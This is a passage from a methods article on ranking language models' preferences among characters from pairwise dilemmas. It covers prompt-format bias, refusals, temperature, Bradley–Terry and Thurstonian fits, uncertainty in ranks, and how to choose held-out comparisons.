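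Even with balanced scenes, individual answers changed with the prompt's format. Oh and Demberg tried eight formats with each of the two sets of labels, varying details such as the marks that separate the instruction from the scenes. For the large Llama 3.1, a new format changed an average of 16 per cent of the answers under the "Case" labels and 25 per cent under "(A)" and "(B)". The model gave the same answer in all sixteen versions for only 12.6 per cent of scenes, and the small Llama 2 did so for none. Some of this variation is random, because the models ran at a setting that lets answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. The comparison doesn't include a figure for how often repeating a prompt changes the answer.

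Oh and Demberg also ran a control in which one option killed a group and the other spared it. The large Llama 3.1 spared the group in 99 per cent of cases under the "Case" labels, so it understood the task. The small Llama 2 spared the group in 90 per cent of cases under those labels but only 51 per cent under "(A)" and "(B)". That is no better than guessing, so its answers under "(A)" and "(B)" are little evidence of any preference. Even the large model fell to 79 per cent when "(B)" came before "(A)". They suspect that this order is too unfamiliar. Randomly assigned identifiers are better than letters in the wrong order because they have no expected order.

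Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are incapable of complex moral reasoning, but for the large model this goes further than the evidence. It was most consistent in choosing to save more lives and to save humans over pets, and the answers that changed may often have been ones where it had little preference between the people. A person with no view on whether to save a man or a woman might also be swayed by the layout of the page.

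Mazeika and colleagues got a much more reassuring result with GPT-4o and its smaller version. They varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels, and the resulting sets of scores correlated strongly. The two findings are compatible because scores average many answers in both orders, so individual errors can cancel out. Their options also ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any measurement would keep those in the same order. Forty fairly similar people are harder to rank consistently, so the researcher should repeat part of the measurement with different labels and wording, and report how much the scores change.

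### Refusals, ties and unreadable answers

Some answers name neither character. The model may refuse, call the two equal, or write something the program can't interpret. Suppose that in ten questions about a nurse and a burglar, the model saves the nurse four times and refuses six times. What the researcher does with the refusals largely determines the result:

| Treatment of the six refusals | Nurse's result | Effect on the ranking |
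|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 of 4 | Pushes the two apart, as if the model had been unanimous |
| Count half a win for each side | 7 of 10 | Pulls the two together, to a gap of about 0.85 |
| Fit them as a third outcome | 4 wins, 6 ties | Keeps near-equality separate from a split vote, but needs an extended model |
| Ask again until the model chooses | Depends on the new answers | May replace refusals with position or label bias |

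Counting half a win for each character is reasonable when the model rates the two as equal. A refusal is harder to interpret, since a model may decline to choose between people it would otherwise rank far apart. Dropping refusals does little harm if they are rare and evenly spread, but often they won't be. A model might answer questions about nurses and burglars but refuse most questions that mention a character's religion, and the scores of religious characters would then depend on a few unusual answers.

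Dropping refusals can also leave more answers from one order than from the other. Suppose a model always answers "A" when it doesn't refuse. With the nurse first, it answers all five questions and saves her each time. With the burglar first, it refuses four times and saves him once. After the researcher drops the refusals, the nurse has five of the six remaining choices. Computing her share within each order and then averaging the two gives 50 per cent, which removes the false preference. But the model may have refused because it was reluctant to save the burglar, so the researcher should report refusals by character and by order.

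Pressing the model for an answer is a poor solution. Oh and Demberg added the instruction "Never ever start your response with 'I'" to block replies such as "I cannot choose". With the "(A)" and "(B)" labels, every valid answer from the small Llama 2 was then "(B)", so the instruction produced more answers but no information about preferences. Excluding models that refuse limits the survey to models that are willing to choose. Like Takemoto, Oh and Demberg left out a larger Llama 2, which declined to choose in most scenes, although they consider declining the ideal response.

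Chawla and colleagues deal with another case, in which the model says that it is choosing at random. They assume that with probability α the choice is a fair coin toss and that otherwise it follows the scores:

p = α/2 + (1 − α) × (the Bradley–Terry probability).

If α is 0.2, no character wins more than 90 per cent of the time, so an occasional random answer no longer forces the scores closer together.

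Answers are often unreadable because of a flaw in the program that parses them. The program can also misread answers. If it looks for the first capital A, it would record "A hard choice, but B" as a choice of A and create a label bias that the model doesn't have. Asking the model to put its choice inside a fixed tag prevents most such errors. The researcher should still save the full replies and read a sample of those that the program rejected.

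### Temperature, probabilities and reasoning

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The temperature setting controls how the software draws from these probabilities. At temperature 1 it uses them as they are, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. Between 0 and 1, the software divides the log-odds by the temperature. If a model gives the nurse a probability of 60 per cent, it saves her in 60 per cent of answers at temperature 1, in 69 per cent at 0.5 and in practically all of them at 0. Repeating a question at temperature 0 therefore gives almost no information about the strength of a preference.

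Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1. When they tried other temperatures on GPT-4o and its smaller version, the average scores correlated at above 0.99, and the number of repeats made more difference. The ranking of the options is evidently stable, but a correlation ignores scale. If halving the temperature doubled every gap between scores, the correlation would still be perfect. The sizes of the gaps in two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same temperature.

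Ten answers also give only a rough estimate for one pair. If the true probability is 60 per cent, the observed share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With open models, the researcher can avoid this error by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" and dividing the probability of "A" by their sum. One call per order is enough, so 780 pairs take 1,560 calls. The method can mislead when neither letter is likely. A model might give "A" 3 per cent, "B" 1 per cent and the start of a refusal most of the rest. The division then gives "A" 75 per cent, based on the 4 per cent of cases in which the model would have chosen. The researcher should therefore report the sum of the two probabilities as well. Many commercial services don't reveal full probabilities, so the researcher has to count answers instead.

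Reading the probabilities works only if the model answers at once. Many recent models can first write out a long chain of reasoning, which providers often call thinking. That reasoning may settle the choice before the model answers, so the final letter can have a probability near 1 even if the model would have chosen the other character in another run. The researcher then has to sample the whole reply several times instead. Asking for a short reason before the choice can influence it in the same way, though less strongly, while asking for the reason afterward can't affect the choice.

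Neither setting, reasoning on or reasoning off, reveals a model's "real" preferences. If the aim is to predict what users will see, the setting should match the one they use. Otherwise, it is worth running a hundred random pairs in both settings before choosing one, since a ranking from one may not hold in the other.

### A complete protocol

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* publishes its full procedure, including the exact prompts. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries rather than invented characters, and does not balance their attributes. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report clear differences in the models' answers about whom they favour, trust and want to see succeed.

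For people, the dashboard uses four questions: whom the model would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome more, whom it trusts more to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more. It uses three questions for companies and two for countries. The program asks about every pair once in each order, with thinking disabled. The model gives a brief reason and then its choice inside a tag. The program drops refusals and unreadable replies, fits Bradley–Terry scores to the wins, and converts the scores to Elo ratings. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of being chosen over the other option.

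With forty people, this design would take only 780 × 2 = 1,560 calls per question, and each person would still appear in 78 choices, which is enough for a rough ranking. The two answers for any single pair are much weaker evidence. Suppose a model without position bias picks one person over another 70 per cent of the time. Both answers will favour that person in 49 per cent of cases, the answers will split in 42 per cent, and both will favour the other person in 9 per cent, so a reader who looks up one pair may find no clear winner or the wrong one.

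A split between the two orders could come from position bias, indifference or a real preference that happened to vary, and two answers aren't enough to tell which. The program never asks an identical question twice, so the data don't directly show how often the model contradicts itself, which is needed to estimate a repeatability ceiling. If the model refuses in one order, the pair depends on a single answer with nothing to offset its position bias. The dashboard's files record both refusals and splits as a "tie", so anyone reusing them would need to check the separate entries for each order to tell them apart. The label "Person A" always goes with the first name, and each question has only one wording, so the effects of labels and phrasing are unknown. The published method mentions no held-out pairs.

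Most of these gaps would take little work to fill. For example, asking the model about a random hundred pairs four more times in each order would add 800 calls per question and show how many of the splits come from position and how many from chance.

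## Turning the choices into a ranking

The model's answers are collected in a table of how often each character won against each opponent. Researchers commonly use four methods to turn such a table into scores: win rates, Elo, the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model. The nurse, the shop owner and the burglar from the opening example are enough to compare the methods. The model chose the nurse over the shop owner eight times out of ten, and the shop owner over the burglar eight times out of ten. The nurse and the burglar are the held-out pair.

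### Win rates

The simplest score is a character's average win rate, also called the Borda count. Chawla and colleagues define it as

bᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σⱼ p̂ᵢⱼ

where N is the number of characters, p̂ᵢⱼ is the share of choices in which character i beat character j, and the sum covers every opponent j. When some pairs are missing, the researcher can only average over the opponents each character actually met. The nurse then gets 0.8, the shop owner (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5 and the burglar 0.2.

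Ranking characters by win rate needs no special software, but it ignores how strong their opponents were. Suppose a teacher meets only the burglar and wins 90% of the time, while a nurse meets only the shop owner, who usually beats the burglar, and wins 80% of the time. The teacher ranks above the nurse, even though the nurse faced a stronger opponent. Adaptive pair selection makes this worse because it pairs characters of similar strength, which pulls all the win rates towards 50%.

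If the model answers every pair equally often, win rates give exactly the same order as the Bradley–Terry model. Liusie, Raina, Fathullah and Gales tested the two methods in 2024 on comparisons made by language models. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the results were almost identical when all comparisons were available, and Bradley–Terry had a small but consistent advantage when some were missing. So with forty characters and all 780 pairs, the win rate is a good check on a more elaborate fit. If the two orders differ, there is probably a mistake in the code or an imbalance in the data.

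A character's win rate doesn't directly predict how often the model will choose that character over a particular opponent. With win rates of 0.8 for the nurse and 0.2 for the burglar, the model will probably choose the nurse in most dilemmas between the two, but estimating the percentage requires an assumption about how differences in win rate translate into probabilities.

### Elo

Elo ratings come from chess. Every character starts with the same rating, usually 1500, and the program goes through the choices one at a time. After a choice between i and j, it updates i's rating:

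Rᵢ ← Rᵢ + K × (S − E), with E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

S is 1 if i won and 0 if i lost, E is the result the ratings predicted, and K sets the size of the steps. j's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. An upset therefore changes the ratings much more than an expected win does.

The result depends on the order of the choices, because each step starts from the ratings left by the previous one. In the ten choices between the nurse and the shop owner, with K = 32, the nurse ends 98 points ahead if her eight wins come before her two losses, and 160 points ahead if the losses come first. A 98-point lead implies that she wins 64 per cent of the time and a 160-point lead implies 72 per cent, although she won 80 per cent of the ten choices.

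A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a measurement, so its last answer should count no more than its first. In chess, recent games should count for more because players improve and decline. A smaller K reduces the effect of the choices' order, but it then takes many more choices to move the ratings away from 1500. Averaging the ratings over many random orders also helps, but fitting all the choices at once is simpler.

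Some studies fit Bradley–Terry scores but still report them as "Elo". The Center for AI Safety converts its dashboard's scores with the formula Elo = 1500 + 400 × score / ln 10. Only the scale comes from chess. On that scale, the nurse leads the shop owner by 241 points, regardless of the order of the answers. Readers should check which procedure produced a paper's Elo ratings.

### Bradley–Terry

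The Bradley–Terry model gives each character a score θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The gap between two scores is then the natural logarithm of the odds. The nurse beat the shop owner eight times to two, which gives odds of 4 and a gap of ln 4, or 1.39. The gap between the shop owner and the burglar is the same. The nurse is therefore 2.77 above the burglar, which means odds of 4 × 4 = 16 and a probability of 16/17, or 94.1 per cent. This prediction uses no direct comparison between the nurse and the burglar. It relies on the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain, which can be tested on held-out pairs.

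With only two pairs, the scores reproduce the data exactly. With 780 pairs they almost never can, so the researcher looks for the scores under which the observed choices would have been most probable. This is maximum likelihood. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the program maximises

ln L = Σ wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j)

over all ordered pairs. At the maximum, each character's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

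Suppose the nurse won only seven of ten choices against the burglar, and the researcher adds these choices to the fit. The nurse now has 15 wins in 20 choices, the shop owner 10 and the burglar 5. No scores can reproduce 80 per cent for the nurse over the shop owner, 80 per cent for the shop owner over the burglar and 70 per cent for the nurse over the burglar, because the nurse and the burglar are furthest apart in score and should have the most lopsided result. The best fit predicts 68 per cent for each of the first two pairs and 82 per cent for the third. Each prediction is wrong by 12 percentage points, but each character's expected wins still equal their actual wins. The nurse's, for example, are 6.8 + 8.2 = 15. Because the fit matches wins in this way, Bradley–Terry and the win rate agree on the order when the model answers every pair equally often.

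The formula contains only the difference θᵢ − θⱼ, so the zero point is arbitrary. Chawla and colleagues set it with a prior that makes the scores sum to zero.

As a result, a character's score depends on who else is in the set. Suppose forty characters average zero and the researcher adds ten murderers, all at −4 on the old scale. The average falls to −0.8, and resetting it to zero raises everybody's score by 0.8, including the nurse's, even though the model's choices about her haven't changed. Researchers therefore can't meaningfully compare her scores from two studies with different characters, but they can compare the gap between her score and the shop owner's if both studies used the same question and temperature.

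### The Thurstonian model

Thurstone's fluctuating values become a formula if each character's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the character with the higher value wins the choice. Mazeika and colleagues use this version:

P(i beats j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. The square root is there because the difference between two independent fluctuating values varies more than either one alone.

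The simplest version gives every character the same σ. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies this as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) set σ to 1 for all items in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, a study of side effects of fine-tuning. In the running example, Φ reaches 0.80 at 0.842, so each gap between neighbouring characters is 0.842. The two gaps add up to 1.683, and Φ(1.683) is 0.954, so the model predicts that the first character is chosen over the third 95.4 per cent of the time.

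| Method | Scores of nurse, shop owner and burglar | Predicted share for the nurse over the burglar |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 | More than half, without a figure |
| Elo | Depend on K and the order | Depends on K and the order |
| Bradley–Terry | 1.39, 0, −1.39 | 94.1% |
| Thurstonian, every σ = 1 | 1.19, 0, −1.19 | 95.4% |

Bradley–Terry and the equal-variance Thurstonian model give nearly the same results because their curves have almost the same shape. If character A is chosen over B 80 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will be chosen over C 94.1 per cent of the time, and the Thurstonian model predicts 95.4 per cent. Detecting that difference would take more than a thousand choices between A and C. Which model is used rarely matters for the ranking, but their scores are in different units and shouldn't be mixed.

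Letting σ differ between characters matters more. If the shop owner's value fluctuates three times as much as the other two, the same twenty choices imply that the nurse beats the burglar 99.99 per cent of the time. If it doesn't fluctuate at all, they imply 88 per cent. Two pairs aren't enough to tell which is right. With all 780 pairs the researcher can estimate a separate σ for each character, but this nearly doubles the number of quantities to fit. A large σ is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the model's view of a character really varies, or only that the character's description is ambiguous.

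The choices may not fit any of these formulas. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develops a statistical test for whether comparisons could have come from a model of this family, and applies it to a public set of comparisons between chatbots. Comparisons among the nine top-rated chatbots fitted well, but the deviations grew as more chatbots were added and became statistically significant at 21 or more. Choices between forty characters may well fail such a test too. The ranking can still be useful if they do, because a large data set can reveal deviations too small to matter. Chawla and colleagues respond to the misfit in their own data by fitting a mixture of several rankings.

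### Characters that always win

Suppose the shop owner had been chosen over the burglar all ten times. With a gap of 3 between their scores, the Bradley–Terry probability of this result is 0.61. With a gap of 5 it is 0.94, and with a gap of 10 it is 0.9995. A wider gap always fits better, so there is no best value, and the burglar's score falls towards minus infinity. The Thurstonian model has the same problem.

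Software rarely reports this clearly. It usually stops after a fixed number of steps or when the improvements become tiny, then prints a large number that depends on the stopping rule. If two characters win every choice against everyone else and the researcher never compared them with each other, their order at the top is arbitrary.

The usual repair is a penalty on large scores. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores by minimising

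− ln L + (λ / 2) × Σ θᵢ², with λ = 0.05.

The second term, called a ridge penalty, grows as the scores move away from zero, so at some point widening a gap adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit to the choices. The resulting scores are the same as if we had assumed beforehand, as a prior, that they come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The penalty also sets the scale's zero at the average score, because adding a constant to scores that average zero would increase their sum of squares.

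The penalty determines how far apart two characters' scores are when the model always chooses the same one. For ten wins out of ten on a single pair, λ = 0.05 gives a predicted probability of 98.9 per cent, while λ = 1 gives 89 per cent. The answers provide no basis for choosing between these figures. A heavy penalty also distorts scores that didn't need correcting. In the original example, with eight wins out of ten on both pairs, λ = 1 lowers the predicted probability that the model chooses the nurse over the burglar from 94 to 86 per cent, while λ = 0.05 lowers it only to 93.6.

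The same λ can also give different results in two programs. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* enters each pair as one probability instead of as a count of choices. If the shop owner's ten wins are entered as a single share of 100 per cent, λ = 0.05 gives 93.4 per cent instead of 98.9, because the data weigh ten times less against the penalty. A paper should therefore state both λ and how it counted the choices.

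Adding half a win to each side of every pair is a cruder fix that needs no special software. A record of ten wins to none becomes 10.5 to 0.5, or odds of 21 to 1. Whichever fix is used, the researcher should refit the scores with a penalty several times larger and again with one several times smaller. Any ranks that change depend on the prior, as do any claims about how far the top or bottom character stands from the rest.

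Such unanimity can be common. In Autenrieth's data from GPT-5.1, the model chose the same character all ten times in 74 per cent of the pairs. His fitted scores ran from +6.62, for automatically adapting material for a visually impaired learner, to −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior. If every σ were 1, a gap of about 16 would mean that the model chose the lower-scoring character far too rarely for any experiment to detect.

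### How certain are the ranks?

A ranking of forty characters from 1 to 40 looks more precise than it is. In the running example, each gap of 1.39 is estimated from ten choices and has a standard error of 0.79. The nurse's predicted 94.1 per cent chance of being chosen over the burglar therefore has a 95 per cent interval from about 64 to 99 per cent. In a full set of forty, the other 37 characters narrow this interval because each provides an indirect comparison between the nurse and the burglar.

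The bootstrap is the easiest way to get intervals for ranks. It simulates repeating the measurement by drawing new data sets from the old one:

1. For each pair and each order of presentation, draw as many choices as the model gave, at random and with replacement, from its actual choices. The nurse may now have nine wins over the shop owner, or six.
2. Fit the scores again with the same method and penalty.
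3. Record every character's rank.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. A character's 95 per cent interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its recorded ranks.

Suppose forty characters have true Bradley–Terry scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and the model answers each of the 780 pairs ten times. Neighbours' scores are about 0.10 apart, but the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.16 in the middle of the ranking and 0.20 at the ends. Two neighbours in the middle would come out in the wrong order in about one in four measurements. The difference between two characters' scores reaches two standard errors only when they are three or four places apart. Separating neighbours by two standard errors would take about a hundred choices per pair, or 78,000 in all.

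With two choices per pair, as in the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, the distance grows to about seven places. The dashboard's data files include confidence intervals, which are worth checking before quoting a rank. Reporting "between 3rd and 9th" is more honest than reporting "6th". Real scores also tend to form groups with wide gaps between them, so a ranking can reliably separate the groups while the order within each remains unknown.

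Counting how often one character ranks above another across the 1,000 fits is a better way to compare two particular characters than checking whether their intervals overlap, because the intervals can overlap even when the nurse ranks above the teacher in 980 fits. But a researcher who searches 780 pairs for striking differences will find some by chance, so a claim about two characters is safest if the researcher chose the pair before collecting the answers.

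Bootstrapping the repeated answers to each pair gives intervals that are too narrow for characters who always win, because a pair that split ten to nil will split the same way in every resample. Simulating new choices from the penalised fit avoids this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* asked its questions at temperature 0, so resampling repeated answers would make the ranking look almost perfectly certain. With such data, the researcher can resample whole pairs instead. Neither kind of resampling shows how a different wording of the question would change the results, unless the data contain several wordings and the researcher resamples those as well.

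Nutter and colleagues resample the items themselves 1,000 times from a set of 500 and refit the model each time. This shows how much a summary of the whole set would change with different items, but it doesn't put an interval on any single rank. The summary they use is decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability that one item beats the other. It is 0 if every pair is even and 1 if every result is certain. For the nurse, shop owner and burglar, the Thurstonian fit gives 0.70. Qwen3-14B's decisiveness fell from 0.65 to 0.33 on average after fine-tuning on synthetic documents that described a made-up pattern of behaviour. Decisiveness is useful alongside a ranking because two models can rank the characters in the same order but differ greatly in how strongly they prefer one to another.

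### How well a single ranking fits

Mazeika and colleagues argued that if one set of Thurstonian scores can account for a model's choices among 500 outcomes, those choices follow a coherent order. They tested this on 18 open and 5 proprietary models. For each pair, they identified the outcome the model picked more often and counted how often that outcome also had the higher fitted score. They call the result test accuracy, which implies that they measured it on held-out pairs, but they don't state how many pairs they held out.

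Accuracy rose steadily with model size. Larger models were also more decisive across repeated and reordered versions of a question, and they produced fewer cycles. For the largest models, the probability that a random triple of outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a model that chose at random in each pair.

They also trained linear probes, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's value. In larger models, scores from the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted scores. The activations of these models therefore contain information closely related to the ranking. This doesn't establish that the models' choices depend on that information, because a probe could find the same information if the network only represented how good people generally consider an event.

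Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge with scale. There is good evidence for a trend among their models, but part of it may be that larger models answer more decisively. If a small model favours one outcome 55 per cent of the time, the majority of ten answers will go the other way in 26 per cent of cases and the answers will split evenly in another 23 per cent, so even perfect scores would often fail to predict the result. If a large model favours the same outcome 95 per cent of the time, they would almost never fail. Accuracy would then rise with size even if the small model's underlying ranking were just as orderly. Many pairs were also easy because the outcomes differed so much in importance.

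Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the conclusion. They repeat an argument from philosophy that a utility function is easy to fit and that the real test is whether preferences carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from the same set and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, weakening or strengthening the feature that makes it worth choosing. 100 ladders remained after checks by people and another language model. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model's values are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement.

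With reasoning off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, Nano, met this condition in 25.3 per cent of the 3,000 sequences, the middle one, Mini, in 54.1 per cent and the full model in 41.3 per cent. With reasoning on, the figures rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Mini was more consistent than the full model in both settings. The models could order two versions from the same ladder when they saw them side by side. Full GPT-5.4 did this correctly 99 per cent of the time without reasoning, so its failures when comparing the versions with other statements weren't due to misunderstanding the ladders.

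The condition is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because a single dip among the seven win rates counts as a failure. A model that always picks the ladder version, however weak that version is, still passes, because a flat sequence of seven 100 per cent rates contains no dip. Position bias can also cause dips by pulling a rate towards 50 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are not just noise, because noise would have spread them evenly across topics, and they were more common for religion and personal freedom than for saving lives. But noise is most likely to cause a dip when the options are close, and religion and personal freedom may involve more close choices.

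They also fitted a logistic regression to 80 per cent of the combinations of version and statement, and used it to predict the choices on the other 20 per cent. The average AUC was 0.918. AUC is the probability that the regression gives a higher prediction to a randomly picked choice that the ladder version won than to a randomly picked one that it lost. It fell to 0.664 when they shuffled the versions' positions on the ladder, so the positions helped predict the choices. The two studies are compatible, because a single scale can predict most choices well and still get the order of close variants wrong. The result on close variants matters more for a ranking of forty people, who may differ by ten years of age or one past act.

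*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reused the Thurstonian method in 2026 on seven newer models and four subject areas, with 136 to 168 options in each area. The median fit used about 9,100 answers, and the researchers tested each fit on 459 to 701 held-out pairs. Accuracy averaged 0.944 over the 28 fits and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000. Model size made little difference here. The small Qwen3.5 9B averaged 0.936, and the far larger DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.934.

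These results are on held-out pairs, but some pairs were easy to predict. In three areas, the options combined a group with a number saved, such as 1,000 Buddhists or one Hindu. DeepSeek's three highest-scoring options in the religion set each saved 1,000 people, and its three lowest each saved one. A rule of always saving more people would predict many such pairs without taking religion into account. Religion had the highest average accuracy, 0.986. Political policies had the lowest, 0.921, and their options included no such numbers. A set of single characters is more like the policies, so an accuracy near 0.92 is the better benchmark for it.

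Autenrieth's similar figure for GPT-5.1, 92.79 per cent, is in-sample. The fitted scores matched 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs he had used to fit them. Overfitting probably inflated the figure only slightly, because there were so many pairs for only 144 scenarios, but the figure doesn't show how well the scores would predict pairs left out of the fitting. Ties may have lowered it by more. The ten answers split evenly in 1,018 pairs, so those pairs had no majority to predict. If the program counted every even split as a win for one side, guessing would have got about 509 of them wrong, more than two thirds of the 742 errors.

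| Study | Options and models | Result | Data used for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 outcomes, 23 models | Accuracy rises with model size | Held-out, share not stated |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | 136 to 168 options in each of four areas, 7 models | Mean accuracy 0.944 | Held-out, 5% of pairs |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 100 ladders of seven versions, 16 model configurations | Mean AUC 0.918 | Held-out, 20% of version–statement combinations |
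| Autenrieth | 144 scenarios, GPT-5.1 | Accuracy 0.928 | In-sample, all 10,296 pairs |

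## Why comparisons are held out, and which ones

A ranking can match most of the choices it was built from even if those choices follow no order. Suppose that, for each pair, a single coin toss fixed which character a model would choose. The model would give the same answer every time it saw that pair, but its answers about different pairs would be unrelated.

A researcher could choose 39 pairs that link all forty characters without forming a loop, so that exactly one chain of comparisons connects any two characters. The researcher gives one character a score of 0 and each of its opponents a score 1 higher or 1 lower, depending on who won, then scores those characters' other opponents in the same way, and so on. Because there is no loop, the researcher reaches each character only once, and no answer can conflict with an earlier score. The ranking therefore matches all 39 answers, whatever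 they were, but it is right only half the time on the other 741 pairs.

Holding out one of the 39 pairs would not reveal this. Removing that pair splits the characters into two groups with no comparison between them, so the remaining answers can't be used to predict the held-out one.

Loops make contradictions possible, but with few characters the fit still looks impressive. Three characters have three pairs, and three coin tosses can fall in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely ways. Six of these correspond to the six possible orders of three characters, so a ranking can match all three answers. The other two are cycles, where the best ranking matches two answers out of three. On average, the best ranking matches

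(6 × 3 + 2 × 2) / (8 × 3) = 22/24 = 11/12,

or 91.7 per cent of the answers. If someone tosses the coin again for the same three pairs, the ranking matches half of the new results, because the old tosses have no influence on the new ones.

More pairs per character reduce the flattery without removing it:

| Pairs in the data, for forty characters | Share of coin-toss answers that a ranking matches |
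|---|---|
| 39, without a loop | 100% |
| 120, six for each character | 73% |
| All 780 | 59% |

The last two figures are averages for a ranking by number of wins, with ties broken at random. The best possible ranking would match more answers. The averages stay above 50 per cent because each answer adds a win to the character it favours, which makes the ranking more likely to match that answer. With 144 options and all 10,296 pairs, as in Autenrieth's data, the figure would be about 55 per cent. His in-sample 92.79 per cent is therefore far better evidence of an order than 91.7 per cent from three characters, but a reader can't tell that without a calculation like this one. On held-out pairs, the chance level is 50 per cent however many pairs were used in the fit.

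### What a successful prediction supports

If the pair of nurse and burglar is held out, a ranking that predicts the model will save the nurse relies on scores learned entirely from other pairs. If such predictions are mostly right, as they would not be for the coin-toss model, then one number per character largely predicts the model's choices on unseen pairs.

A model can pass the held-out test without having good or deep preferences. A model that always saved the character with lighter skin would pass easily, and so would a two-line program that always saves the younger person. Passing also doesn't show that the preferences hold under another prompt, because the held-out pairs usually share their scene, question and temperature with the pairs used in the fit. A new prompt could reverse the whole ranking, and the reversed ranking might predict the held-out pairs from that prompt equally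 well. All the fits in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* passed, yet the models wrote no better when good work would earn an outcome they ranked highly.

Success also doesn't show that the model weighs the two people against each other. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, studied programs that predict, for example, whether a drug acts on a protein. Under ordinary random splits, a crude rule that ignored the drug and used only each protein's share of known positive results did about as well as advanced models. Similarly, if a model's choices follow a strict order of forty characters, a rule can predict 76 per cent of them by looking at one randomly picked character from each pair. It chooses that character if it is in the top half of the order, and the other character if not.

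This was a flaw for the biologists because they wanted to learn about particular combinations. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore built test sets in which each drug or protein had about as many positive results as negative ones. Doing the same here would be a mistake, because the nurse would have to lose to the other character in half of her test pairs, and this would remove the regularity that a ranking is meant to describe.

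### Five things to hold out

The word "held-out" covers tests of very different difficulty, depending on what the researcher removes from the fit.

| Held out | What the fit still contains | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single choices | Other choices about the same pair | The scores summarise answers that the model repeats |
| Whole pairs | Both characters, against other opponents | The ranking extends to new pairs of the same characters |
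| Whole characters | Other characters who share some attributes | The attributes predict choices about new people |
| Attribute combinations, such as nurses aged 60 | Younger nurses, and people of 60 in other jobs | The effects of age and occupation combine predictably |
| Dilemma templates, such as all shipwrecks | The same characters in other scenes | The preferences carry over to a new scene |

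Holding out single choices is the weakest test. If the model has answered ten times about the nurse and the shop owner and the researcher holds out two of those answers, the other eight largely predict them. With the coin-toss model, every held-out answer is a copy of one in the fit, so the held-out accuracy is the same as the in-sample accuracy, which is 73 per cent for 120 pairs even though the model has no order of preference.

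The same leak occurs when one order of a pair is in the training data and the other is in the test. Suppose the researcher asks about 120 pairs once in each order, fits the scores to the first set of answers and tests them on the second. If the coin-toss model has no position bias, the second set repeats the first, and the ranking again scores 73 per cent. If the model always answers "A", the winner of each pair in training loses in the test, and accuracy falls to about 27 per cent. Shuffling all 240 answers and setting a fifth of them aside doesn't solve the problem, because about four in five of the test answers will still have the same pair, in the other order, in the training data.

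This mistake is possible with any data about pairs. *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?* (2020), which tries to infer friendships from where people's phones have been, warns that if the record for persons i and j is identical to the record for j and i, both should be on the same side of the split.

A simple safeguard is to give each pair a name that doesn't depend on order, for instance by listing its two characters alphabetically. The program then assigns names, rather than individual answers, to training or test, so both orders, all repeats and all wordings of a pair end up in the same set. Chawla and colleagues follow this rule in their five-fold test, holding out all comparisons of a pair at once.

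For most rankings of a fixed set of characters, whole pairs are the right unit to hold out. Holding out a combination of attributes is a narrower test of whether the predictions extend to characters with that combination. In the grid of four ages, two sexes and five occupations, holding out nurses aged 60 removes two characters and the 77 pairs in which they appear. If the predictions fail for those characters but succeed for others, the language model may treat older nurses in a way that neither their age nor their job explains.

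Holding out templates needs more care, because the same pair can appear in several scenes. Suppose the model has chosen between the nurse and the burglar in a fire and in a shipwreck. Fitting the choices from the fire and testing on the shipwreck shows whether the scene changes the answer. To test a new pair in a new scene, the researcher must also remove the comparison between the nurse and the burglar from the fire data. Reporting the two results separately helps, because if only the test on new pairs fails, the model is probably repeating its answers from scene to scene without following one ranking.

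Another way to split the data is by time. *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?* also trains on earlier data and tests on later data, to see how well past patterns predict future friendships. The same split is useful if a provider might update a model during a measurement that takes several weeks.

### Characters the fit has never seen

Holding out characters uses up pairs quickly. With 8 of the 40 characters held out, the 780 pairs divide as follows:

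- 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of two training characters;
- 32 × 8 = 256 mixed pairs of a training character and a new one;
- 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of two new characters.

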